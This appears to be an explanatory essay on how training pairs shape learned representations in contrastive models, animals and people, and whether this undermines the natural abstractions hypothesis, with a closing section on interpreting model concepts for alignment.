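| Training data and size of text encoder | Match different texts of one image | Match corrupted copies of one text | Predict the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
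| 2.16 million images, 33 million parameters | 0.108 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| 50 million images, 33 million parameters | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| 940 million images, 109 million parameters | 0.184 | 0.088 | 0.111 |

All three methods improved with scale, but the gaps between them remained. The best text encoder scored higher than every language model in the study, including Qwen2.5-72B, which has 660 times as many parameters and scored 0.154. Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how the largest current models would score.

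Scale had an effect of its own. Qwen2.5's score rose from 0.102 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.154 with 72 billion, although every version learned by next-token prediction. The increase wasn't steady, since the 32-billion version scored 0.128, about the same as the 3-billion version at 0.125.

Balestriero and LeCun also report that matching different texts needs 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction. Matching reached 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and next-token prediction was at 0.111 after 900 million. But each matching sample contains three texts, so matching used only 14 times fewer tokens. They didn't score the next-token model at any earlier point, so it may have reached this level with fewer samples.

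The score of 0.184 is an average of three runs. A fourth run, with twice the weight on the part of the loss that prevents collapse, scored 0.121. The researchers chose the lower weight for the remaining runs after seeing this result, so they partly selected the setting on the benchmark itself. The average over all four runs is 0.168, still above Qwen2.5-72B. With CLIP's largest image encoder in place of DINOv2, the four-run average is 0.212, effectively tied with Qwen2.5-72B at 0.210. Doubling that loss weight lowered the DINOv2 score by about 0.06, slightly more than the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

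### How much the texts matter

Each web image came with its alt-text, a short description from the web page, and two captions generated by a model that relies on CLIP. Balestriero and LeCun trained further encoders on different combinations of texts to find out how much the generated captions contributed.

| Training texts | Match different texts | Match corrupted copies |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-text and two generated captions, 50 million images | 0.125 | 0.063 |
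| Two generated captions, 50 million images | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| Alt-text, 2.24 million images | 0.060 | 0.055 |

In the last row, a language model wrote the second text for matching by paraphrasing the alt-text, without access to the image. The choice of pairs doubled the score when the texts mixed alt-text with generated captions, but made little difference with either kind of text alone. Replacing alt-text with generated captions raised the score of the method that matches corrupted copies from about 0.055 to 0.092, without any change in how it made its pairs. In these runs, the content of the texts therefore mattered at least as much as the views.

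The choice of views made a larger difference to retrieval. The researchers fitted a rotation between the text encoder and DINOv2, then counted how often the correct Flickr caption was the closest to its photograph. With training on generated captions alone, this happened 38.6% of the time when the encoder had learned to match different texts and 32.5% when it had learned to match corrupted copies of a text. With alt-text alone, the figures were 23.3% and 18.0%.

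A further set of runs mixed the two kinds of pairs in different proportions to test how far extra training can replace better views. With corrupted copies only, retrieval rose from 22.1% after 5 million samples to 31.0% after 80 million, slightly above the 29.2% that matching different texts achieved after 5 million. According to a formula fitted to these runs, with ten times as many training samples, the share of pairs made from different texts could fall to about half its original level without reducing retrieval. An earlier fit to fewer runs gave about a quarter, so the size of this trade-off is uncertain. The formula predicted retrieval in 85 new runs about as accurately as repeating a run with another random seed would, but it overestimated retrieval in very long runs that included pairs of different texts.

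On the Wikipedia benchmark, the effect of using more images depended on how the encoders were trained. With the number of training samples fixed, encoders that matched different texts improved from 0.090 to 0.115 as the number of images supplying the texts rose from 0.41 million to 50.9 million. Encoders trained only on corrupted copies stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 over the same range.

### Agreement that differences in pairs do not prevent

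Models trained on quite different pairs still agree well above chance. In the video experiment, even the encoders trained on crops of one frame and fragments of one caption scored 0.039, about four times the chance level. Most of this kind of agreement lies in a few leading directions. In the Flickr experiment, after the best rotation, the correlation between image and text representations was 0.70 along the text encoder's main direction and fell to about 0.1 by the 60th. Balestriero and LeCun note that this fits their theory, which predicts that directions with large eigenvalue gaps stay shared even when the pairs differ. They add that noise in the weaker directions would produce the same pattern.

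This agreement is consistent with the view-based account. Crops and captions both tend to preserve what kind of object a picture shows, so models trained on either should share that factor. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also predicts this. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would need to test a factor that one pairing scheme preserves and the other removes, such as hue for models A and B.

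The view-based account has more trouble explaining results from matching images to captions without any known pairs. Balestriero and LeCun used a method by Schnaus and colleagues (2026) that lines up two representations using only the relations within each one. The score is the fraction of candidates that end up closer than the correct match, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a large set of photographs, the encoder that matched different texts scored 0.018 and the one that matched corrupted copies scored 0.026, so the choice between them mattered little. The small next-token model did badly, at 0.287, but Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model, scored 0.018. On this measure, a large enough language model did as well as the encoder with better views. The views mattered more on a smaller set of Flickr photographs, where the encoder that matched different texts ranked the correct caption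 first 16.4% of the time on average and no other kind of encoder tested exceeded 0.3%.

The amount of data about each input also affects similarity. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found that the models agreed more about frequent words than rare ones. A model's objective and size are the same for every word, so they can't directly explain the difference. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that representations of rare words are noisier because the models have seen fewer examples, though frequent and rare words may differ in other ways too. Since larger models often train on more text, some of the apparent effect of model size could come from seeing more examples of each word.

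## Does human visual experience act as a view scheme?

People also learn to see without labels, from pairs that nobody designs. Our eyes jump to a new point several times a second, and each jump moves the image of every object across the retina. Turning a cup in the hand shows another side of it, and walking towards it makes it look larger. If the brain treats images that arrive close together in time as positive pairs, human concepts should not depend on whatever changes from one moment to the next. A model might then need similar pairs to share those concepts.

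In the running example, a glance acts much like one of model B's crops. Within a fraction of a second, an object's position on the retina changes, but its shape, its hue and the lighting rarely do. The hypothesis can therefore explain why we recognize a cup wherever it appears. It doesn't explain as well how we treat colour. Toddlers tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape, so a child who learns "cup" from a red cup will usually use it for a blue one.

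### Breaking tolerance in monkeys and people

Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognizing objects, respond more strongly to some objects than to others. This pattern mostly holds when an object moves or changes size, a stability that researchers call tolerance. In *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, Li and DiCarlo (2008) altered the normal sequence of images that monkeys saw as they moved their eyes. The neurons' tolerance for position changed within hours.

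A second study, *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation* (Li and DiCarlo, 2010), tested size instead, without eye movements. Li and DiCarlo recorded from two monkeys and, for each recording site, chose an object P that the neurons preferred and an object N that drew a weaker response. A monkey might see a medium-sized P for 100 milliseconds, then a large N. When the medium-sized object changed to a small one, it stayed the same object. For other sites, the object switched at the small size and stayed the same at the large size. The monkeys saw both sizes equally often, so only the pairing differed.

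If the brain learns from pairs in time, it should start to treat a large N as another view of P. At the swapped size, the neurons' preference for P fell by an average of 9.2 spikes per second for every 800 swaps, but it didn't change significantly at the control size. A smoother version of the experiment, in which one object gradually morphed into the other, gave a similar result. Across both versions, 17 of 42 sites showed a significant drop at the swapped size. Only 3 did at the control size, about as many as expected by chance.

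This experiment isolates the effect of pairing about as well as is possible in a living brain. However, the monkeys were adults, and a session of about two hours removed only about half of the average site's preference. The experiment shows that pairs can alter tolerance, but it doesn't show that pairs created it. Li and DiCarlo did find some evidence that pairs can create tolerance. Sites that began with a weak preference at the control size preferred P more strongly after many normal pairs.

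*Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance* describes an experiment by Cox and colleagues (2005) in which people moved their eyes towards an object at one side of a screen. In half of the trials, the object changed identity during the eye movement, without the participants' knowledge. Li and DiCarlo note that such swaps changed people's ability to recognize objects across positions much as they changed the neurons' tolerance.

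### A learning rule that neurons could follow

A brain that only pulled successive responses together would face the problem of collapse. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, propose a rule that avoids it without negative examples. Let $W_j$ be the strength of the connection from input neuron $j$, $x_j$ that neuron's activity, and $z=f(a)$ the receiving neuron's response to its total input $a$. The connection changes according to

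$$\frac{dW_j}{dt} = \eta\, x_j\, f'(a)\left(-\frac{dz}{dt} + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_z^2}\,(z-\bar z)\right),$$

where $\bar z$ and $\sigma_z^2$ are the running mean and variance of the response, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. When the response rises from one moment to the next, the first term weakens the connections that are active, which makes successive responses more alike. The second pushes responses away from their average, and it grows stronger as the variance shrinks. Together they do the work of the alignment term and the spreading term in a contrastive loss, using only information available at the neuron.

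Halvagal and Zenke applied the rule separately to each layer of a deep network, with an extra term that decorrelates neurons. A linear classifier then identified objects in photographs with 63.2% accuracy. Without the rule's first term, accuracy fell to 27.0%, below the 31.6% that a classifier achieved from raw pixels. The rule also reproduced the changes in monkey neurons after altered experience. But the photograph test used randomly transformed copies as successive images, so it is stronger evidence about whether the rule works than about what natural experience teaches.

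### Chicks raised with one object

Researchers can't control everything a child sees, but they can with chicks, which walk on their first day. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and grew up in white chambers. For the first week, each chick saw a single virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object and another showed an unfamiliar one, and the researchers measured which one the chick spent more time near. The chicks recognized their object from 11 new ranges of viewpoints as well as the familiar one.

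The natural succession of views seems to matter for object recognition. Wood (2016), in *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, found that chicks developed object recognition in worlds where objects moved smoothly, and that it was impaired where they did not. The required smoothness can't be very strict, though, because Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that chicks could learn to recognize an object across viewpoints from just three images, 15 degrees of rotation apart.

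Evidence about speed is contested. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to replicate a report that chicks prefer slowly rotating objects after equal exposure to slow and fast ones. With objects like those in the original study, the chicks strongly preferred the fast one. This weakens one argument for slow experience but doesn't contradict the results on smoothness, because the study tested preference rather than recognition.

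The content of the images also matters. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a moving object that had ordinary surfaces learned to recognize it, while chicks raised with a moving line drawing of the same object did not. Both groups saw changing viewpoints of one shape, so pairs that hold shape fixed are evidently not enough for learning to recognize an object if the images lack ordinary surface features.

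### Separating pairs, variety and built-in structure

Pandey and colleagues recreated the chambers in a video game engine and trained networks on what a moving chick could have seen there. Some networks learned only from pairs of frames no more than about 300 milliseconds apart, with no augmentations. They learned to recognize the object across viewpoints, and most matched the chicks' pattern of easy and hard viewpoints about as well as an individual chick matched the average. Some of that agreement could arise because certain views are harder for any visual system.

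Comparing trained and untrained networks shows how much comes from the architecture. Guessing would give 50%.

| Convolutional network | Training pairs | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | neighbouring frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | augmented copies (SimCLR) | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | augmented copies (SimCLR) | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The largest untrained network did nearly as well as the smallest trained one. Convolution applies the same local operation everywhere in an image, so these networks tolerate some changes in position even before training. The middle row shows that pairing frames across time isn't necessary for this task, since augmented copies of single frames worked very well.

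In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested whether networks group new objects by shape or by colour. They used 16 test objects, four shapes in four colours, and compared the average similarity between objects of the same shape with the average similarity between objects of the same colour. Untrained transformers, which lack the spatial structure of convolutional networks, grouped the objects by colour.

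The researchers trained the networks on a simulation of another chick study, in which the only object had two faces, each with its own shape and colour. All the networks in this experiment also received the usual augmentations, including colour changes. The researchers then altered the virtual chick's experience.

| Experience | Transformers group by shape? | Convolutional networks group by shape? |
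|---|---|---|
| Free movement | yes, except the smallest | yes |
| Same frames in random order | no | no |
| No head movements | partly | yes |
| Jumps between places, with no views in between | partly | yes |
| Jumps along a single line only | partly, with one exception | yes |

Shuffling the frames isolates the effect of pairing, because the set of images stays the same. It changes the teaching signal rather than just removing it, since the loss still pulled together neighbouring frames and so often matched one face of the object with the other. Because shape no longer stayed fixed within pairs, the block-identifiability theorem gives no reason to expect the networks to keep shape information.

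The effect of restricting movement is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to less varied views, but when a chick holds its head still, the images within each pair are also more similar. A better comparison would keep every image from the free-movement run and change only which ones are paired. Another could remove images while keeping the typical difference between paired images the same.

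Chance also affects the results. The exception in the last row was a three-layer transformer that learned to group by shape while jumping only from side to side. When the researchers trained ten more copies in that condition, four succeeded, compared with nine of ten trained with free movement. The convolutional networks succeeded under every restriction, which suggests that built-in structure can make up for missing experience. A brain that starts with such structure might therefore be able to learn from less varied pairs than a transformer needs.

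### Why time alone does not remove colour

In the two-faced object, shape and colour always went together, so pairing views close in time gave the networks no reason to prefer one over the other. The colour augmentations may have determined which one they preferred. Pandey and colleagues tested this by training separate models on video from head cameras worn by graduate students. Each model learned from neighbouring frames and at most one kind of augmentation. The models grouped objects by colour when trained with no augmentation or with only blur, flips or crops, and by shape when trained with only greyscale conversion or colour changes. The researchers found the same pattern in two more collections of head-camera video.

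We would expect this result if pairs determine content, because a red cup is still red 300 milliseconds later. *Time to augment self-supervised visual representation learning* (2022) reports consistent results. Adding pairs in time to the usual augmentations raised average category recognition accuracy by 3.7 to 26.6 percentage points, depending on the method and the environment. Pairs in time alone did rather badly, which the researchers tentatively attribute to a failure to ignore colour.

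A longer time window would help a learner ignore the colour of the light, but not the colour of the cup. Something else must lead people to group cups of different colours together. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the eye provides the missing augmentation. Colour vision is sharpest in a small central region of the retina and fades towards the edge, so a surface can look more or less colourful as the eye moves.

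They tested the idea by filtering the head-camera videos through artificial retinas, with colour at the centre and grey elsewhere, and removing all other augmentations. All but the smallest transformer grouped objects by shape when the colour region was small, roughly like that of a human eye, and by colour when it was larger. With a more realistic retina, which also blurred the edges and moved its centre to salient parts of the scene, the models grouped objects by shape at both sizes of colour region that the researchers tried.

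The networks may have learned shape because colour changed within pairs, in which case the body helps determine how views are paired. But a small colour region also removes most of the colour from the videos, so the networks may have learned shape because they rarely saw colour. Training on entirely grey video would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### What models learn from children's video

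Head cameras on children more closely approximate the pairs that people receive. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used about 500 hours of video from three children. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) report in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* that the resulting model categorized objects well on some small datasets. The BabyView collection is larger and more varied, with 863 hours from 31 children in the version that *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses.

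Children also choose what they look at. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used head-camera videos and eye-tracking from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers. The researchers cropped each frame around the point where the toddler was looking, then trained networks to match crops that were close in time. These networks recognized objects better than networks trained on crops around random points or on crops that did not follow eye movements. The rule for making pairs was the same in each case, but the content of the pairs differed, since a toddler who keeps looking at a toy produces several successive views of it.

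Handling objects adds further variation. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) found that infants see objects from more diverse views than their parents do. In *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (2023), Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues trained networks on videos of people turning objects in their hands. Treating different viewpoints of an object as positive pairs improved classification, and the benefit held across different gaps between the viewpoints. This makes sense for classification, because turning an object doesn't change what it is.

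Speech could pair images that would never occur close together in time. If a child hears "cup" while looking at a red cup and later at a blue one, the word links the two images. *EgoBabyVLM* concludes from earlier work that models can learn links between words and objects from children's recordings, but that it is still unclear how robust and general this learning is. The transcripts are also noisy. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), automatic transcripts of BabyView speech had a word error rate of 35%. A model trained on such transcripts will often pair a scene with the wrong word, even though the child may have heard the right one.

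### Do models end up seeing as people do?

If human concepts depend on human pairs, models trained on augmented photographs should make different mistakes from people. Geirhos and colleagues compared eight self-supervised networks and 24 supervised ones with over 130,000 human responses to distorted or altered pictures. They measured error consistency, which is how much more often two observers are right or wrong on the same pictures than their accuracy alone would predict:

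$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Two people who each classify 80% of pictures correctly would, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them. The average consistency between people was 0.32, which in this example would mean agreeing in this way on 78% of pictures. Networks were much less consistent with people than with each other. As noise increased, people spread their errors over many categories, while several networks classified nearly every picture as a clock.

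These networks date from 2020, and they differed from people in their images and architecture as well as their pairs, so we can't attribute the gap to the pairs alone. Self-supervised networks also made errors on the same pictures as supervised ones, which is harder to reconcile with the view-based account. Labels treat all photographs of a class as equivalent, while self-supervised training matched two crops of one photograph. But each self-supervised network also had a final classifier trained on ImageNet labels, which may have made the two groups more alike.

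The choice of augmentations did seem to affect one human-like trait. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, most of the networks followed the texture, whereas people strongly favour shape. The SimCLR networks followed the texture in about 60% of cases, less often than most of the other self-supervised networks. Geirhos and colleagues relate this to earlier work by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, who found that augmentations influenced the preference for shape more than architecture or objective did. *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022) also reports a benefit from video, although replacing photographs with video changes both the images and the pairs.

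Comparisons with brain activity appear to favour convergence without human pairs. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies of language models, including some models that also process images or sound. Larger and more capable models generally predicted brain activity better, which the reviewers take as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In one of the studies, however, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed when researchers compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and design.

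These scores can also hide differences in invariance. In 22 of the 25 studies, researchers fitted a linear map from the model's representation to brain activity. Such a map can leave out anything in the representation that the brain region doesn't use. If a region responded only to shape, models A and B could both predict its activity perfectly, even though they differ in their invariance to hue and position. Predicting the model's representation from brain activity would reveal the difference, because activity that doesn't vary with hue couldn't predict the part of model B that encodes it.

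## Does dependence on views undermine the natural abstractions hypothesis?

If people and models learn whatever stays the same across their paired views, they may end up with different concepts of the same world. The natural abstractions hypothesis predicts instead that many different learners, including people and AI systems, will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts, such as trees and cars, because of how the world is structured. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes a similar prediction, but about how trained networks arrange their inputs rather than which concepts a learner has.

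### What the hypothesis claims

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the observation that most details of a physical system don't matter far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but we need only its angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. If balls bounce in a box without losing energy, small uncertainties about their positions and speeds soon grow until we can predict nothing about individual balls. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction.

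Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of learners find approximately the same summaries. Wentworth treats the first two claims as empirical and hopes to prove theorems about the third. The long-term aim is a tool that finds the abstractions in any environment, much as a thermometer measures temperature.

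*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a later post on the theory, uses the speed at which people learn words as evidence that they share concepts. A one-megabyte picture has 8 million bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures, and specifying an arbitrary rule for which ones show a dog would take about that many labels. People usually work out what "dog" means from one to five examples, so they must share a fairly short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word.

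But people also have similar eyes, brains and needs, so this doesn't show that the shared list comes from the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) generalizes the objection, arguing that when learners converge on the same abstractions, similarities between the learners explain almost all of the agreement.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee a translation between two learners' concepts. Suppose the data come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two photographs. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

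- **Mediation:** once we know $\Lambda$, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone.

In symbols,

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

For example, one artist draws random green and purple lines and sends a copy of only the green ones to a second artist, who adds new purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent over the two drawings because both drawings contain them and nothing else in one drawing helps predict the other. If we treated the drawings as a positive pair, the green lines would be the content. The latent includes everything the two drawings share (mediation) and nothing else (redundancy).

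The link with contrastive training goes a little further. The redundancy error of a part is $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see that part. Daniel C, in *Daniel C's Shortform*, adds up these errors over $n$ parts:

$$\sum_i H(\Lambda \mid X_i) = n\,H(\Lambda) - \sum_i I(X_i; \Lambda).$$

For a fixed latent entropy $H(\Lambda)$, maximizing the parts' mutual information with the latent minimizes the total error. Contrastive training has a similar goal, because it keeps outputs spread out across inputs while making the views of each input yield the same output.

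The translation theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probability to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ and each have a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's. Redundancy means that Alice's latent equals both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Once Bob's latent is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent goes with exactly one value of Alice's.

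Conversely, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as a latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$. A guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use must cover this one, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of $X_2$, so it satisfies the redundancy condition. If both learners have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, as with two encoders that have the same content.

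The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were the output of such a function applied to Alice's, his would determine hers, but nobody could practically compute hers from his.

### A biased coin

Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times.

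The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because once we know it, seeing the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. The majority result of the first batch is approximately redundant, because we can read it from the first batch with certainty and usually guess it correctly from the second. After we see the second batch, our remaining uncertainty about that result averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

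This figure makes sense because 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so we are unsure which side won the first batch only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then bounds the uncertainty in the majority result, given the bias, by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful proof lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, below both bounds.

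If we split many flips of a biased coin into two large batches, the bias is approximately a natural latent over the batches, because we can estimate it well from either one. But *Natural Latents: The Concepts* shows that three single flips of the same coin have no natural latent, even approximately. Redundancy requires that we can work out the latent from any one flip. A flip has only two outcomes, so the latent could carry at most one bit, and the flips often differ. A weaker form of redundancy requires only that we can still work out the latent after leaving out any one part, and the bias meets this requirement when there are many flips. Whether a natural latent exists can therefore depend on how we divide the data into parts and which form of redundancy we require.

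### An album with two natural latents

The results on views suggest the following argument against the hypothesis:

1. A learner recovers what its pairs hold fixed.
2. A designer chooses the pairs.
3. The abstraction that the learner recovers is therefore relative to the designer.

This reconstruction applies the identifiability theorems to a hypothesis they were not written to address. The block-identifiability theorem supports the first premise only under idealized conditions, and the second premise is weaker when the pairs come from video or captions.

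The theory of natural latents has a similar dependence. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two learners can agree on a way to divide their observations into parts, and they call this assumption crucial.

Suppose an album has 64 photographs, one of each of eight objects in each of eight rooms, and each room is lit differently. We choose which photographs to pair as $X_1$ and $X_2$.

| How the photographs go together | Natural latent | Size |
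|---|---|---|
| Same object, with each room chosen at random | object | 3 bits |
| Same room, with each object chosen at random | lighting | 3 bits |
| Same object and same room | object and lighting | 6 bits |
| Both photographs chosen at random | none except a constant | 0 bits |

In every case, each of the 64 photographs is equally likely to appear as $X_1$. But a learner who groups the album by object finds identity, and one who groups it by room finds lighting. The two latents are independent. The translation theorem doesn't apply to these learners because they disagree about which photographs occur together.

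A learner's goals, like its training pairs, could affect which abstractions it learns. *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two agents that each control a six-by-six grid of pixels, with the same view of the grid and the same limits on program length. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and the other for a white rim around a black square. The post predicts that the first agent will represent the two halves, and the second will represent the rim and the square. This thought experiment is untested, but the prediction is plausible because neither agent has any use for the other's categories.

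### Does the same latent appear under many divisions?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a latent reflects the structure of the world if many different divisions lead to it. According to *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, this is common. We can estimate the temperature of a gas from any large enough chunk, so the choice of chunks hardly matters as long as they are far apart. We can also tell that an animal is a dog from its face, fur, bark or genome, and sorting animals by any of these gives much the same groups. In the post's account, the environment, rather than the agent, determines which concepts are available to learn.

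This works well for temperature and for kinds of animal. It doesn't settle the album case, where as many pairs of photographs share an object as share a room. Outside the album, an object's shape stays fixed in more kinds of natural pairs than lighting does, so a learner that favoured latents common to many divisions would probably favour shape over lighting.

Someone still has to decide which divisions count. A commenter on the same post points out that any group of dogs may have a natural latent, such as the properties that three-legged grey dogs share. Twenty dogs can form over a million groups, too many for a learner to track a separate concept for each. The commenter concludes that the theory needs a principle for predicting which latents a learner will pick up.

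The size of the parts matters too. Another commenter notes that the state of one atom doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms. Someone replying suggests requiring only that most random samples of 2% of the atoms identify the animal. They add that this simple version fails because one can construct artificial data where any 2% of the parts reveal the answer but a single part reveals nothing. They describe the problem as an active topic of research.

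### Do physics and tasks narrow the choice?

If a theory allowed every way of dividing things into parts, it would imply abstractions almost everywhere. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Math* imagines a collection of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. A good method should find no concept that covers them all. But nearly everything in the world is slightly correlated, so a search that could split each item in any way would probably find some piece they share.

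Another commenter in that discussion expects physics to rule out most divisions. An agent's sensors and limbs occupy particular places at particular times, so its observations already come in local chunks of space and time.

Requiring variables to be local would exclude some awkward cases. Suppose two distant particles are always on the same side of a line, and are otherwise independent. The side is a natural latent over their positions. If we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, the side is no longer redundant, because the distance doesn't reveal it. The first description is more local, since the midpoint and the distance each depend on both particles' positions. But physicists often find the second description useful.

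The claim that low-dimensional summaries survive at a distance leaves open which distance matters. Locality doesn't settle this, because frames one second apart and frames six hours apart are both local chunks of the same footage, but only those one second apart reliably share the same daylight. Similarly, a gear's angle matters to someone standing next to the machine, but noise would wipe out any trace of it in another galaxy.

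The learner's tasks may narrow the choice further. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that convergence requires similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. An agent with a black-and-white camera, for example, won't form the concept of blue. The post warns that adding all these conditions nearly reduces the hypothesis to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

A defender in the comments accepts only one of these conditions, that the learners share mostly the same environment, and adds that they must be capable enough. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as science and technology advanced. On this view, a narrow agent uses some of the natural abstractions, and a general-purpose one can learn nearly all of them when it needs to. The defender says it would count against the hypothesis if capable, general-purpose agents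 in the same environment failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed.

Another commenter adapts the pixel game by putting both agents on one board. Each has to predict the other's moves, so the first agent has a reason to represent the rim and the square. This is a good reply to the original example, but it works by making one agent's goals part of the other's environment.

These replies imply that models A and B are not a counterexample to the hypothesis, because neither is a general-purpose agent. An encoder that has discarded hue can't recover it from its own output, whereas a person can build an infrared camera to detect light the eye can't see. But if differences between narrow encoders can't refute the hypothesis, similarity between them is also weak evidence for it.

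Narrow learners can still partly test the hypothesis, because its defender expects them to learn abstractions from a discrete set rather than a continuous range. Training on pairs that hold the content strictly fixed leaves the content's factors mixed together in a block. Klindt and colleagues found sparse changes in natural video, and these do separate the factors under their model's assumptions. This is some evidence that the structure of the world can make abstractions discrete where designed pairs do not.

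### Can an answer be objective if it depends on the question?

Another defence is that abstractions depend on the division but are not arbitrary. The designer chooses whether to group the album by object or by room, but the photographs then determine what each group has in common. Anyone who groups them the same way should therefore find the same common features.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a physical example in which two cylinders of gas push against each other through connected pistons. At equilibrium they have the same pressure, but their temperatures can differ. Two distant chunks of gas from the same cylinder share both temperature and pressure, while chunks from different cylinders share only pressure. The natural latent therefore depends on which chunks we choose, but temperature is still a real property of the gas when the chunks don't share it.

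Philosophers have a similar dispute about natural kinds, which are categories that reflect the structure of the world rather than human convention. John Dupré rejects a traditional view that there is a single correct way to divide things into kinds. His "promiscuous realism" holds that there are many legitimate ways to classify things, based on different real similarities that matter for different purposes. A cook and a botanist can sort the same plants differently without either being wrong. On this view, a pairing scheme selects one of many sets of real similarities.

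Promiscuous realism answers the charge that designers invent abstractions, but it doesn't show that learners converge on the same ones. Two learners could both find real categories and still share none, as in the album example. The natural abstractions hypothesis also requires that capable learners end up drawing mostly the same distinctions. Physics, common tasks and latents that appear under many choices of views support this claim, more strongly for shape or temperature than for lighting.

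Social categories also fit this defence. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* discusses laws, which people can change by agreement. An alien observer who wanted to predict human behaviour would still need a concept of the existing laws, because courts and police apply them fairly consistently. The alien couldn't change the laws by classifying its observations differently.

### Reading a model's concepts in human terms

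Wentworth expects that if the hypothesis is true, building AI systems that do what people want will be much simpler. People care about things like trees and other people, not about the states of individual particles. If most learners form the same concepts, a person could specify such things precisely and expect a model to have a matching concept.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem supports a narrower claim. If a person and a model make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and the model's latents fully explain how those parts are related, then the model's latents determine any natural latent the person uses. The two could then use words for the natural latents they share, but they would still have to find out which words refer to which latents, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do this.

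If abstractions depend on the division, this guarantee covers only concepts that are natural under a division the person and the model share. For other concepts, a translation might still exist, but we would have to check each case. For example, a person who grouped the album by object could misread a model trained to group it by room. A description of the model's training pairs would probably help, since it would show which factors the model was trained to keep.

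Even if models share a set of natural latents, someone looking for one of them could mistake another for it. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that if "good" is a natural abstraction, then so is "seems good but is actually bad". Someone searching a model for its concept of goodness would have to tell the two apart.

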